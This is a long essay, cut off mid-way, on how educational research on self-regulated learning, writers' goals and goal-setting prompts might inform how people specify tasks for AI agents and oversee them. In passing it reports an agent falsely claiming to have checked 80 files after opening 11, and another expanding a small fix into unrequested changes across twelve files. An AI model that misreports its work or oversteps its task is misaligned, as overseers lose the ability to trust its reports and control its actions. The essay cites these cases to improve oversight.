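# Goal-setting and goal-monitoring scaffolds from education, and their use in overseeing AI agents

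## How self-regulated learning describes work toward a goal

Self-regulated learning is learning in which the learner sets goals, monitors progress toward them and adjusts. The subject is usually traced to a 1986 symposium of the American Educational Research Association, according to *Classic and modern models of self-regulated learning* (Tinajero, Mayo and colleagues, 2024). Education researchers have since built many scaffolds for learners who regulate their learning badly. A scaffold is a support that helps someone do what they would not yet do unaided, such as a planning form, a checklist or a set of questions for a tutor to ask.

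People who give AI systems long tasks face a related difficulty in saying what they want, checking whether the work is on track, and sometimes changing their minds halfway. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input between steps. The overseer is the person who assigns the agent its task and is responsible for the result.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described one such job to Fortune (2026). A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check 80 files, note any problems and repair those it could. The agent supplied a full report and said it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. A user who came back hours later and read only the report could not have told whether the agent had been working toward 80 checked files or toward a document that looked complete. Fortune (2026) also covered an earlier and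 different failure, in which an agent that had worked for weeks in a test inbox lost its user's original instruction in her real one, and she ran to her computer to deal with it.

### Metacognition and Zimmerman's three phases

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, though some authors use the word more narrowly. The educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman, for example, limits it to awareness and knowledge of one's own thinking, and treats self-regulation as the wider process of directing thoughts, feelings and behavior toward goals. *Modeling self-regulated learning as learners doing learning science* describes two levels at which a learner works. At the object level, the learner looks for information and picks tactics. At the meta level, the learner gathers evidence about whether those tactics suited the conditions, worked, and were worth the effort.

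*Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner* (Zimmerman, 2002) begins with Tracy, a student who does little to regulate her own learning. She has a mathematics exam in two weeks. Her only study goal is to do as well as she can, and her standards are too vague for her to judge how well prepared she is. She crams for a few hours and blames her difficulties on a lack of ability.

Zimmerman divides what Tracy is missing into three phases that repeat:

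- Forethought comes before the work. The learner analyzes the task, sets goals and plans, with more or less confidence and interest.
- Performance is the work itself. The learner applies the chosen strategies and keeps track of how they are going.
- Self-reflection comes afterwards. The learner judges the result against some standard, decides what caused it and reacts.

A student's judgment about what caused a result affects the next round of forethought. A student who blames a poor score on fixed ability has little reason to change anything, while one who blames the strategy they used can try another.

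Some experimental evidence supports the whole cycle. *A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) describes a study that trained 50 college students in basketball free throws. Three groups learned the processes of one, two or all three phases, one control group only practiced, and another did not practice. The more phases a group had learned, the better it shot. But 50 students across five groups is a small sample, and success is much easier to judge in a free throw than in most school essays or many of the tasks people give to agents.

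### Winne and Hadwin's four phases

Zimmerman's model is the most widely used. Of 198 recent publications that Tinajero and colleagues found drawing explicitly on models of self-regulated learning, 51% relied on it. Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin's 1998 model came second, at 35%. Panadero considers it less intuitive and notes that it includes little about emotion. Its strength is its detailed account of how a person compares work with a goal, which is the part an overseer most needs.

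Winne and Hadwin describe four phases.

In **task definition**, the learner works out what the task is. In Winne's *Learning Analytics for Self-Regulated Learning*, the learner surveys the resources and constraints that may affect the work, including the time allowed, the available tools, and the learner's own knowledge and misconceptions. The learner also predicts the results of particular actions.

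**Goal setting and planning.** The learner chooses standards and a way to meet them. Winne defines a goal as a set of standards, for the product or for the way of working. A standard may refer to the learner's own earlier results, a fixed criterion or other people's results. An instructor or someone else may set it instead of the learner. The learner can also try the plan out mentally before acting on it, and may revise it or return to the task definition as a result.

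**Enacting tactics.** The learner carries out the plan and makes small corrections. While working, the learner gets feedback from outside, such as a classmate's comment, and from their own sense of pace or certainty. Goals can also change at this stage, as they often do for writers mid-draft.

**Adaptation.** The learner considers a larger change. Winne's example is a student who stops working on a problem and returns to the assigned readings with a new goal of filling major gaps in knowledge. The student may make the change at once or save it for future tasks.

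The phases do not follow a strict order. A learner can monitor the work in any phase and return to an earlier one. Panadero also notes Winne's emphasis that a learner may not discover a mistake until a later phase. For example, a student who misreads an assignment on Monday may not find out until Friday, when the essay is nearly finished.

Panadero points to a theoretical review that assembled 113 studies supporting the model. According to the same review, the adaptation phase needs a clearer account, particularly of how long-term changes come about. It seems fair to treat the model as a well-supported description of the parts of the process, but to be more careful about using it to predict what a learner will do next.

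### Comparing the product with the standard

Winne and Hadwin distinguish five elements within each phase, which they abbreviate as COPES: conditions, operations, products, evaluations and standards. A study session shows how they fit together. *Self-Regulated Learning* (2017), a University of Victoria handout, advises students to include a time frame, a learning action, a concept and a standard in a study goal. In its example, a student plans to spend Sunday from 2 to 4 pm making flash cards of German food vocabulary and self-testing with them. The session succeeds if, by the end, the student can recall the German word 80% of the time when shown the English one.

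Suppose there are 40 words, so the standard is 32, and the student stops at three o'clock to go through the cards.

| Element | Meaning | At three o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Resources and constraints that bear on the work | One hour left, a set of cards, whatever German the student already had |
| Operations | What the learner does with the information | Making cards, self-testing |
| Products | What the operations have created so far | 22 words recalled from memory |
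| Standards | Criteria for judging the product | 32 words recalled from memory |
| Evaluations | The result of comparing product with standard | 10 words short |

Everything else depends on the comparison in the last row. Tracy has no standard for judging whether 22 words is good or bad. A student who has one knows the size of the shortfall and can respond to it. The student could change the operations by putting aside the 22 known cards and drilling the other 18, change the conditions by moving somewhere quieter or asking a friend for help, or change the standard by settling for 25 words.

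Each of these can close the gap between the product and the standard, but only the last changes the goal. Someone watching a satisfied student stop studying could not tell which had happened.

A real goal usually contains several standards, so a single overall judgment can hide which ones were met. The student might finish on time but recall only 28 words, which meets the standard for time but not the one for recall.

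### Understanding the task and setting the goal

Now suppose the student reaches 32 words by four o'clock, which meets the session's goal, but Monday's quiz also asks for each noun's gender and plural. The student does badly because they misunderstood the task and set a goal that would have been sensible for a different one. There was nothing wrong with the plan, the effort or the checking.

Zimmerman's forethought phase covers both understanding the task and setting goals. Winne and Hadwin separate these steps, which is probably the most useful feature of their model for oversight, because errors in the two steps need different remedies. A student who understands the task but sets a poor goal needs help with goal setting. More careful monitoring does not help a student who has misread the task, because the student checks the work against their own standard, not the teacher's.

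The University of Victoria handout explains why tasks are easy to misread by sorting the information about them into three types. Explicit information is what the instructor states, such as the topic, length and deadline. Implicit information, which the instructor usually does not talk about, includes the assignment's purpose and how it fits with the rest of the course. Contextual information concerns the norms of the discipline, such as its citation style. A student who has only the explicit information has to guess the rest. Winne adds that instructors sometimes supply no standards because they expect students to be able to judge the work already. Students without standards may look for examples and try to work out the standards from them.

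The counterpart for agents is the under-specified objective, an instruction that leaves open choices that matter to the person who gave it. The software writer Tian Pan (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a flaky test, a software test that passes on some runs and fails on others. The test passes after three minutes, but the agent carries on. It "improves" a helper function that the test never touched, renames a parameter and starts reorganizing other code, until the change runs to twelve files and four hundred lines. The instruction included a standard for success but none for when to stop. A colleague would probably have understood that the rest of the code should stay as it was, but nobody had written that down.

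The case of the 80 files is different because the instruction, though loose about what to fix, explicitly said to go through every file. The failure was in the work or the checking, and then in the report. A fuller statement of the goal would have helped Pan's user, but it is much less clear that it would have helped Russell's.

To tell such cases apart, an overseer needs more than the finished product. Winne similarly argues that an observer can see students regulate their learning only when they adjust something, so the observer needs data gathered over time. Asking students is a weak substitute, because their accounts of how they study may not match what they do in a particular session. Winne prefers traces, the marks that ordinary work leaves behind, such as a highlighted sentence or a reopened note. The user's discovery that the agent had opened only 11 of the 80 files was evidence of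 this kind, and it contradicted the agent's account.

A trace such as a highlighted sentence shows that the student judged the sentence against some standard, but not which standard. Winne's solution is to invite students to tag what they highlight with labels such as "unclear" or "important", which makes the standard visible too. Agents' logs have the same limitation. A list of opened files is good evidence of what an agent did, but it provides little evidence of what would have counted as enough.

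An overseer can use the five elements as a list of things to find out about an agent, without assuming that the agent regulates itself as a student does.

### Scaffolds, and who does the regulating

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term scaffolding in 1976, in an article on tutors who helped young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, quotes their definition, a process that lets a child or novice reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts", and sorts what the tutors did into two groups. One was narrowing the task and drawing attention to the features that mattered, and the other was modeling more advanced solutions. The tutors also kept judging how much help the child needed. A printed checklist cannot do that, and Pea complains that much educational software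 could not either. Pea would also reserve the word "scaffolding" for supports that somebody eventually withdraws. A broader use that includes permanent supports is more convenient for AI agents, since an overseer may have no reason to remove a form that helps.

A scaffold brings a second party into the learner's work, so it matters who regulates whom. In self-regulation, people set, monitor and adjust their own goals, even when they work with others. In co-regulation, one party supports another's goal-setting, monitoring or adjustment, as a tutor does by asking a student what the essay is meant to show. In shared regulation, several parties set, monitor and revise a common goal together. Panadero warns that researchers have used "co-regulation" inconsistently, but the useful distinction is whether one member guides the process, as in co-regulation, or it comes out of an exchange within the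 group.

*Applying models of self-regulated learning to understand engagement with digital health interventions* extends Winne and Hadwin's model beyond the classroom to people following health programs on their phones and computers. In these programs, as in the classroom, the person with the goal also does the work. But when an overseer assigns a task to an agent, the overseer holds the standards, the agent carries out the operations, and the two may define the task differently.

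### Three meanings of transfer

In education, transfer commonly means a learner's use of something already learned on a new task. Here it refers to whether a method that works in education also works for overseeing agents. This involves three separate questions, because a scaffold might support the overseer, the agent or the exchange between them. A single classroom aid, such as a form with blanks for the intended outcome, the audience, the constraints and the signs of success, can serve in all three ways.

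The scaffold can be given to the overseer, who fills in the form before assigning the task. Because a person still does the thinking, experiments with students apply fairly directly. The match is imperfect, though, because students set goals for work they will do themselves and notice problems as they go, whereas an overseer may not be watching while the agent works. Tests of this use should measure whether overseers who use the form give better instructions and catch more departures from them.

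**Scaffolding the agent.** The agent receives the form with instructions to fill it in and consult it at intervals. Studies of students are weak evidence about whether this works, even if the prompts are worded similarly. A form may help a student by making them stop and think, or by teaching them something they remember next time, but there is no particular reason to expect the same text to affect an AI system in the same way. It might work better or worse, and only experiments on AI systems can show which.

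When a scaffold supports the exchange between overseer and agent, the agent drafts the form, the overseer corrects it, and either can reopen it if the work turns up something unexpected. This is closest to co-regulation. It comes near to shared regulation if the agent's proposals can change the goal, although the overseer still decides whether to change it. Relevant research covers tutoring, group work, and how people and AI systems ask each other questions. Success would mean that overseer and agent are working from the same goal afterwards, which is harder to measure than the quality of an instruction or the accuracy of a result.

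Success with one use of a form does not guarantee success with another. An agent might follow its form faithfully after the overseer approved the wrong goal without thinking it through. A neatly completed form could also make an overseer more confident in an agent that is no more reliable than before.

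## How writers form and change their goals while writing

People starting a report or an essay often can't yet fill in a form with blanks for the intended outcome, the audience and the constraints. They have a topic and some idea of who will read it, and they work out what they want to achieve as they write. Flower, Schriver and colleagues (1989), in *Planning in Writing*, treat this kind of writing as an ill-defined task, one with no ready-made picture of the problem and no standard way of solving it. Someone who has to justify a policy, for example, must decide what a good justification would be in that situation, as well as write one. The draft then changes the problem, because each new paragraph limits or suggests what can follow.

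The student in the German vocabulary session could set the standard at 32 words before making any cards, but a writer, in Winne and Hadwin's terms, is still choosing standards while making the product. Architects and composers do much the same, but researchers have followed writers closely since the late 1970s, and writing leaves behind notes, drafts and crossed-out sentences. Writing is probably the best-studied case of people pursuing an objective that starts out incomplete and changes as they work. An overseer who gives an agent a loosely worded task and amends it two days later has the same kind of objective.

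### Thinking aloud as evidence of goals

Much of what researchers know about writers' goals comes from Linda Flower, a scholar of rhetoric, and John Hayes, a cognitive psychologist, who worked together at Carnegie Mellon University. They borrowed the think-aloud protocol from research on problem solving. Their 1980 paper *Writing as Problem Solving* describes a typical session. The writer received a topic and an intended audience, then worked for about an hour while saying aloud whatever came to mind. The researchers recorded the session, transcribed it verbatim, and kept the essay and all the notes. They searched the transcript for remarks that revealed a plan, a goal or a criterion, such as a reminder to keep things simple for ten-year-olds.

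Transcripts of writers at work show how they deliberately change their goals and which ones they give up. A reader can't identify the abandoned goals from the finished essay alone. One writer, who had to discuss the case for and against abortion for a hostile audience, initially planned to argue that women are entitled to decide how many children they have. Midway through the session she returned to the point and dropped it because her readers would disagree. Another writer had set himself three separate issues to cover. After considerable work, he saw how they were related and combined them under one heading.

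### The 1981 model and its hierarchy of goals

The best-known statement of the model is *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, which Flower and Hayes published in 1981. It divides writing into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning includes generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating means putting ideas into sentences, and reviewing means reading and editing the result. A monitor determines when the writer switches between these processes. The name "monitor" is a little misleading, because comparing the text with standards is mostly part of reviewing.

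Hayes and Flower had already allowed for writers who polish each sentence before thinking about the next, as well as writers who plan the whole essay first. The whole writing process can also take place within a larger one. One writer noticed that readers would have trouble following her from one sentence to the next, so she went through the entire process again to insert what amounted to a small essay between them.

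Flower and Hayes separated process goals from content goals. Process goals are instructions writers give themselves about how to work, such as to doodle for a while or come back to something later. Content goals cover what the writer wants to say and what effect it should have on the reader. Writers break broad goals into a hierarchy of subgoals that keeps growing throughout the session. They therefore do much of their task decomposition (splitting a goal into parts to do and check separately) after they have started writing.

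One writer, an English teacher, was assigned to describe his job for the readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. Flower and colleagues quote long passages from his protocol, which illustrate three patterns from the 1981 paper.

He began by exploring and consolidating. He jotted down "English teacher (rather than professor)" and thought about how girls of that age see the subject. He guessed that some like English because it is tidy and others dislike it because it seems prim. Then he pulled these thoughts together into a goal: "By God, I can change that notion for them." Changing anyone's mind about English was not part of the assignment.

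Flower and Hayes call the next pattern "state and develop". The teacher wanted to put his readers in the right frame of mind, so he planned to open with a question, place them in a situation, move on to his job in general and tie it to their interests. He then had to choose the situation, and settled on the first day of class.

When he tried to write the opening, he fell into a pattern called "write and regenerate", in which the writer produces prose instead of more plans and learns from what is wrong with it. His first attempt invited readers to imagine their first day of college English, and he found it banal. He rejected another version as too abstract and a later one as something that "might have a place in Dickens". Because these attempts failed, he returned to planning with narrower aims and finally decided to ask the reader a direct question.

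Narrow aims of this sort are middle-range goals, which lie between a broad intention and the next sentence. A writer who plans to change readers' view of English still has to work out how to open the essay, and can't judge whether the essay is achieving its purpose just by choosing a better word. Flower and Hayes predicted that middle-range goals would distinguish good writers from poor ones, who would depend on very vague or very small goals. The later study offers some support, because its novices rarely set middle-range goals when turning a plan into text. But Flower and colleagues were partly reanalyzing protocols from the 1981 work, so this was not an independent test.

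If the prediction is right, an overseer who asks an agent for a persuasive 2,000-word report has specified a broad goal and a narrow one, but not the goals in between.

Hayes and Flower acknowledged that the model had no mechanism to explain why goals change. They assumed that goal setting must respond to failures in organizing and translating, but did not have enough data to say how.

### Knowledge-driven, schema-driven and constructive planning

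Not every writer develops goals as the teacher did. Flower and colleagues think that much depends on which of three strategies directs the work.

In knowledge-driven planning, writers mainly tell what they know, in roughly the shape in which they know it. This is quick and works when that shape suits the reader. Schema-driven planning follows a familiar form, such as a haiku or a children's story about a mad scientist, which supplies most of the goals. Constructive planning is slower and riskier because writers have to set goals, criteria and procedures for the particular task. Most writing mixes the three. The teacher constructed his overall plan but could rely on a familiar form to tell an anecdote.

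Knowledge-driven planning in adults resembles what the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia called knowledge-telling. *Discovery Through Writing* (Baaijen and Galbraith, 2018) summarizes how Bereiter and Scardamalia distinguished this from knowledge-transforming. In knowledge-telling, people write ideas down in the order they come to mind and make only surface revisions. In knowledge-transforming, they rework ideas to suit a purpose and a reader, and may understand the topic differently afterwards. Adults who plan from knowledge search their memories more deliberately than children do, but their main goal is still to tell what they know.

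Flower and colleagues saw this fail in a graduate program in public policy. A group of students had to evaluate the Federal Aviation Administration's guidelines on wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can cause air crashes, and recommend their own guidelines to readers who included policy makers as well as technical experts. Their final report was mostly technical description and did not address the request for an evaluation and guidelines. Only one student was an expert on the technology, and the group had received criticism of its drafts, so too much expertise and too little feedback don't explain the failure very well. The assignment was explicit, like the instruction to check 80 files. This was only one group, observed without a comparison, but it suggests that people can read a clear instruction and still not adopt its goal.

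Schema-driven planning can fail even when the writer meets every requirement. Writers of military technical manuals worked to an 80-page specification, and the Navy required a ninth-grade reading level, which in practice meant sentences averaging 20 words. In interviews that Flower and colleagues cite, the writers seemed to see their job as copying the style and format of the latest manual that had met the specification. They considered whether readers would understand the text only where the specification required it. The researchers traced the problem to the writers' failure to treat each requirement as a subgoal of helping someone use the equipment, not to the specifications themselves. An overseer who lists many checkable standards but leaves out the purpose runs a similar risk.

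Constructive planning has five features. Writers build an initial picture of the task, generate a network of working goals, integrate those goals with their plans and knowledge, instantiate abstract goals by finding words that carry them out, and resolve conflicts. The teacher's protocol includes an example of integration. While listing what teachers do, he noticed a chance to speak to parents as well as girls. He asked himself whether this had taken him too far from his contrast between teachers and professors, decided it was hard to say yet, and carried on.

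How writers first picture the task seems to matter a great deal. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers looked at everything the writers planned before they began to write. All the writers of effective essays had given some thought to topic, purpose, form, audience and other goals specific to the task. The less successful writers left out several of these and were especially likely to neglect purpose. Some novices wrote better essays for teenage readers than some experts did, and extensive early planning predicted quality better than expertise did. This is a correlation, and people who plan more may also care more about the result, but it gives some reason to expect that a prompt about purpose would help.

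### How experts and novices handled their goals

The detailed comparison covers nine writers: three experts, who were English teachers with fellowships in rhetoric; three students who had sought help at a university writing center; and three students whose teachers considered them poor writers. Flower and colleagues mapped each writer's goals, leaving out those that concerned a single sentence. They then counted how many later goals branched from each goal, directly or through others.

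| Group | Goals for each writer | Average links per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 103, 43, 80 | 10.3 |
| Students who had sought help | 42, 59, 63 | 4.7 |
| Students identified as poor writers | 35, 38, 19 | 3.4 |

Talking more does not fully explain how the experts differed from the students. The expert with 43 goals had fewer than two of the students, but she averaged 11.6 links per goal, while those two students averaged 5.1 and 2.9. She fitted a familiar kind of narrative into a well-connected plan. The experts also returned to earlier goals and explicitly checked their progress on them two and a half times as often as the students who had sought help. The researchers consider these counts too small to support a strong hypothesis.

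The analysis of conflicts covered six students and five experienced writers, two of whom were added for this purpose. Both groups noticed conflicts at about the same rate. More than half of the students' conflicts were general complaints about the text, such as "This is bad." Only 5% of the students' conflicts arose among their goals and plans independently of the text, compared with 40% for the experienced writers. Discovering that two aims are incompatible before writing the page takes much less work than discovering it afterward.

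The groups also resolved conflicts between goals differently. One student, describing her job as a barmaid, wanted to be interesting, which to her meant being a little racy, but she assumed that the magazine would not print anything racy. She kept writing introductions, judging each by one aim or the other and throwing it away, until she was on her fourth. She never considered another way of being interesting. An experienced writer who felt a similar conflict between the assignment and an interesting essay decided to explain why she had chosen her job, which satisfied both. The experienced writers made a new plan or combined their goals in over a third of conflicts, compared with 2 out of 40 for the students.

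But even in an hour of writing, experts repeatedly forgot major goals, which sometimes caused problems later, and lost workable plans after an interruption. After a break, a writer might return to an early version of a goal they had since reworded or improved several times. Outlines help little with this because they record what the text will contain, not what the writer is trying to do.

Flower and colleagues therefore recommend aids that make goals as visible as content, so that writers can inspect and revise them. They also want writers to be able to recover earlier plans, because a newer plan that looks better may fail in practice. Such an aid would resemble a goal record, which is a written, versioned statement of the current goal, its standards and who changed what. Flower and colleagues did not test such an aid, and they warn that a rigid, step-by-step one could lower the quality of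 good planners' work to what the aid supports.

### Criticisms and later models

The researchers treat the expert-novice findings as hypotheses, which makes sense because with three people in a group, one unusual writer can change the average a great deal. Mapping goals also takes judgment. Judges who did not know the protocols were between 48% and 81% accurate when they tried to identify where writers returned to earlier goals. English teachers with fellowships in rhetoric may also be unusually ready to talk about audience and purpose.

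Writers who think aloud can report only what they are aware of, so a goal that never appears in a transcript may still have guided the work. Baaijen and Galbraith add that talking may disrupt writing or make it more explicit than it would otherwise be. An agent's written reasoning may have similar limitations.

Hayes has changed the model considerably since 1981. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) adds motivation, working memory and transcription (physically getting words down). Hayes removes planning and reviewing as separate processes. He regards writing out a plan as a small writing task of its own, because it involves setting goals, generating ideas and putting them into words, and he takes a similar view of revision. He also removes the monitor, which looked like a master process in the original diagram, though he and Flower had meant it only to represent a writer's habit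 of planning first or planning along the way.

The newer model puts more weight on how writers understand the task. Hayes describes an experiment with college freshmen, who typically revise by fixing spelling and grammar and ignore larger problems such as organization. He and David Wallace suspected that these students could revise well but had the wrong idea of what revising was. Eight minutes of instruction on what experienced revisers do greatly improved the students' revisions. A short explanation may therefore be enough of a scaffold when people have the skill but have misunderstood the task.

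Studying a writer alone for an hour with a tape recorder also leaves out the colleagues, editors and deadlines that influence most writing at work. *Writing as Problem Solving* lists only the assignment and the text written so far as relevant parts of the writer's surroundings. *A Writer(s)-within-Community Model of Writing* instead assumes that a community and its writers' mental resources together shape and constrain a text.

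A more basic disagreement concerns how writers discover what they want to say. Galbraith and Al-Saadi, in *A dual-process model of L1 writing processes*, argue that problem-solving models neglect how much of a writer's knowledge is implicit. In their view, writers retrieve some ideas already formed and adapt them to their goals, but form others for the first time while writing sentences.

Baaijen and Galbraith tested this with 78 students in the Netherlands. The students spent ten minutes listing ideas about society's growing dependence on computers and the internet. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend five minutes writing either an outline or one sentence summing up their opinion. All the students then wrote an article for the university newspaper in 30 minutes. Software logged their keystrokes, so they did not have to talk while writing. Before and after writing, they rated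 how much they knew about the topic.

Overall, better articles did not go with larger gains in understanding, although they should if solving problems for the reader is also what teaches the writer. Students reported larger gains when they reworked the structure of the whole text. Those who had written only the one-sentence summary also gained more if they produced sentences quickly and revised them as they went, although this style went with poorer articles. Among students with outlines, those who wrote this way gained less. Among students who restructured the text despite having an outline, those who wrote better articles tended to gain less.

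The study measured understanding only by students' ratings of their own understanding on a seven-point scale, and the results are complicated. Still, earlier research has consistently linked outlining to better texts, so a detailed early plan may improve the text while giving the writer fewer chances to discover that the goal should change. An overseer who leaves all the drafting to an agent might miss such discoveries altogether. This is a conjecture, because every student in the study wrote their own article.

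Writers also differ in how much they like to decide before they start. Driscoll (2025), in *Planning, Tinkering, and Writing to Learn*, used interviews, writing journals and survey data from 198 scholars to describe three styles among expert academic writers. Planners outline extensively before they write, discoverers write to find out what their ideas are, and hybrids do some of both. A planner would probably find it easy to fill in a form that requires a complete goal at the start, but a discoverer might have to guess, then correct the guesses after seeing a draft.

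## Prompts that help a person state a goal and break down a task

Teachers use prompts as small as a blank line on a worksheet, along with planning sheets and whole courses of lessons, to help students choose standards and make a plan, the two jobs in Winne and Hadwin's second phase. An overseer has similar jobs before handing work to an agent. Goal specification means stating the intended outcome, audience, constraints and signs of success, and task decomposition means breaking the work into smaller parts. Well over a hundred experiments have tested whether a stated goal helps people with their own work, and one large recent experiment tested prompts of this kind on people telling an AI system what to write.

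### Templates, planning sheets and lessons

The simplest scaffold is a template, a sentence or short form with gaps to fill. Take Tracy, whose only goal for her mathematics exam is to do as well as she can. With the four parts that the University of Victoria handout asks for, she might write:

> On Tuesday from 4 to 5 pm I will solve ten quadratic equations without my notes and get at least eight right.

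Tracy now knows when to start and what to do, and at five o'clock on Tuesday she can tell whether she succeeded. She will need several goals like this before the exam, so writing them makes her divide the course into topics. But the goal is little use if the exam does not cover quadratic equations, so the template also needs a line that reminds her to check what the teacher said.

On this account, a good self-set study goal is one the student can finish in a sitting and check without help. It can be hard to find out whether students set such goals. McCardle (2015), in *Self-regulated learning in and across sport and academic domains*, describes a study with Allyson Hadwin, co-author of the four-phase model, that compared two kinds of self-report in a sample of 263: a questionnaire about a single session of studying for an exam, and a diary about setting one study goal and trying to reach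 it. The two agreed more on some points than on others. Anyone testing a template would do well to collect the goals people write with it, and not only ask them afterwards whether their goals were clear.

A planning sheet does more to break down the task for the writer. For an argument, it might have boxes for the main claim, the reasons, the likely objections and the order in which to present them. These boxes cover only the content, so the sheet also needs a line for the intended effect on the reader.

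Teachers can also set product goals, which are specific features the finished text should have. "Write to the head teacher about keeping the library open" gives a student a task and a reader. "Give three reasons, and answer the objection she is most likely to raise" adds two product goals, both of which the student can check before handing in the letter. Students working to such goals may repeat the mistake of the military manual writers, who met every requirement but forgot the person using the equipment.

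The most elaborate scaffold is self-regulated strategy development, a teaching program by the education researchers Steve Graham and Karen Harris. The Texas Center for Learning Disabilities summarizes its four parts as picking a topic, organizing a plan, modifying the plan while writing, and self-regulating by setting goals and monitoring progress. The third part is unusual among these aids because students learn from the start that the plan will change.

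In this program, a teacher explains each step, whereas people given only a form must already know how to fill it in. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, recommends this kind of explicit teaching for planning and goal setting. It advises teachers to introduce several strategies for each part of writing, so that students learn to choose among them, and it expects writers to use the strategies automatically as they gain experience. This is scaffolding in Pea's strict sense, because the teacher intends to withdraw the support. A planning form in an AI product usually comes with no teaching, so good results from the full program are weak evidence that the form alone would work.

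### How much a stated goal helps

The best-known account of why goals help is goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from experiments on performance at work. They hold that a goal improves performance if it is conscious, specific and difficult (beyond what the person usually achieves). A runner with such a goal might aim to take seven seconds off a hill run rather than just to do their best.

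Researchers usually express the benefit as the difference between group averages, measured in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the advantage of specific goals over vague ones or none ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, and the advantage of difficult goals over easy ones ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

Some of those reviews included correlational studies, and most drew on research about work. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* is a stricter meta-analysis of 384 comparisons with 16,523 participants. It includes only randomized trials in which the two groups had the same treatment apart from the goal. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the control group was simply trying to do its best. The average effect was 0.34, with 0.45 for difficult goals and 0.25 for both easy and moderate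 ones. Most of the difficult goals were still achievable, and too few trials used extremely ambitious goals to determine their effect.

Small trials with striking results were overrepresented, but the result held up when the researchers kept only the larger trials, which gave 0.38. Nearly all the trials also lacked a description of how people were randomized. About two-thirds of the comparisons used university students, and about half involved short mental tasks, such as completing a maze in a set number of moves.

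Two further findings bear on form design. Goals had larger effects when people set them publicly, and *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* reports a similar advantage for making progress public or writing it down. Goals also had larger effects when they matched the outcome that researchers measured. The average effect was 0.37 when the two were the same, such as losing weight, and 0.18 when they were related but different, such as a goal of resisting certain foods and a measurement of weight. A goal seems to help mainly with the thing it names, so a person filling in a form should try to name the result they care about rather than a convenient stand-in.

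How much of this applies to an overseer is debatable. In about three-quarters of the comparisons, someone else set the goal, much as an overseer assigns work to an agent. But the goal went to a person, who may have done more sit-ups because a target made them try harder. An overseer who writes a goal for an agent does not do the work, so any benefit has to come from clearer thinking and a clearer instruction, neither of which the trials measured.

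Research on writing comes a little closer, since a writer has to turn a goal into a text for someone else. Estimates of how much goal setting helps vary widely. *Teaching Children to Write* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments in grades 4 to 6, ranked goal setting first among the teaching methods it compared, with an average effect above 2. Taken literally, this would move an average pupil ahead of roughly 98% of the class. Tech & Learning's *New Research* reports an effect of 0.44 from a later analysis by Graham, whether the teacher or the student chose the goals. Prewriting activities, such as discussing ideas or sorting them with an organizer, had an effect of 0.49.

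The lower figures are easier to believe and fit better with the 0.34 for goals in general. The very high one may be due to overlap between the goal and the marking. If a teacher tells pupils to give three reasons and the markers reward reasons, scores will jump without the pupils becoming much better writers. The matching effect in the broader meta-analysis makes this explanation plausible but does not show that such overlap raised the scores here.

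### Targets on unfamiliar work

Locke and Latham expect goals to help less when a task is complex, meaning that it requires many separate acts and decisions, but the evidence is mixed. One earlier review found that complexity reduced the effect of goals for individuals. Another found no reduction for groups, perhaps because a group has more skills to draw on. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* found, across 225 comparisons, that complexity did not change how much goals helped. But the tasks included mazes, archery and Lego models, which are very different from writing a legal brief or migrating software, so the finding is only limited evidence that goals would help as much with that kind of work.

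Experiments by Latham and others found that when people do not yet know how to do a task, a specific and difficult target for results can lead to worse performance than an instruction to do their best. The usual explanation is that people chase the target before they have found a workable method. In these conditions, people do better with a learning goal, which is just as specific but is about finding something out, such as a set number of strategies, instead of reaching a score.

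*The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a meta-analysis, found that process goals, which concern how the athlete carries out the action, had the largest effect on performance, at 1.36. This finding is not a test of learning goals.

Suppose an overseer wants a faster website and has never given an agent this sort of job. A performance goal would be to cut the loading time by 40%. A learning goal would be to identify three causes of slow loading and estimate how much work each would take to fix. The learning goal looks like the better place to start, because the overseer does not yet know whether 40% is easy or unrealistic, or what the agent might sacrifice to reach it. The experiments support this reasoning only for the overseer's own learning. They provide no evidence that an AI system handles a learning goal better than a performance goal.

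A form for a new kind of task could have the overseer first state what they need to find out, then set a target. Most goal templates start with the target.

### A planning panel in an AI writing tool

Some researchers have built goal-setting aids into software that uses language models. *SRLAgent* (Ge, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning environment based on the game Minecraft that takes college students through Zimmerman's three phases. Students who used it improved their self-regulated learning skills, with an effect size of 0.23. The system combined goal setting with feedback, tutoring and play, so the contribution of goal setting can't be isolated. It was also designed to help people study rather than to oversee AI agents.

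*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. The researchers, who work at Microsoft Research, recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The main analysis includes 297 people, who each wrote two workplace briefs with AI help. One brief was a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week. The other advised a consulting firm's client on how to launch hybrid work. The order of the two briefs varied, and each of the five best briefs on each topic earned a £20 bonus.

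Everyone worked with a chat window, connected to OpenAI's GPT-5.3, beside a document they could edit. They could send as many messages as they liked. For the first brief only, 153 people, chosen at random, also had a planning panel with two stages:

1. After the participant typed a request, the panel displayed editable fields for the message, the target reader, the outcome wanted in that reader, the main objective, and the scope and depth.
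2. The panel then offered possible lines of analysis, a structure for the brief and critical points to consider. The participant could accept these, change them or ask in ordinary language for different ones.

An AI model generated the panel's options from the participant's request and earlier choices. The writing assistant drafted the brief only after both stages.

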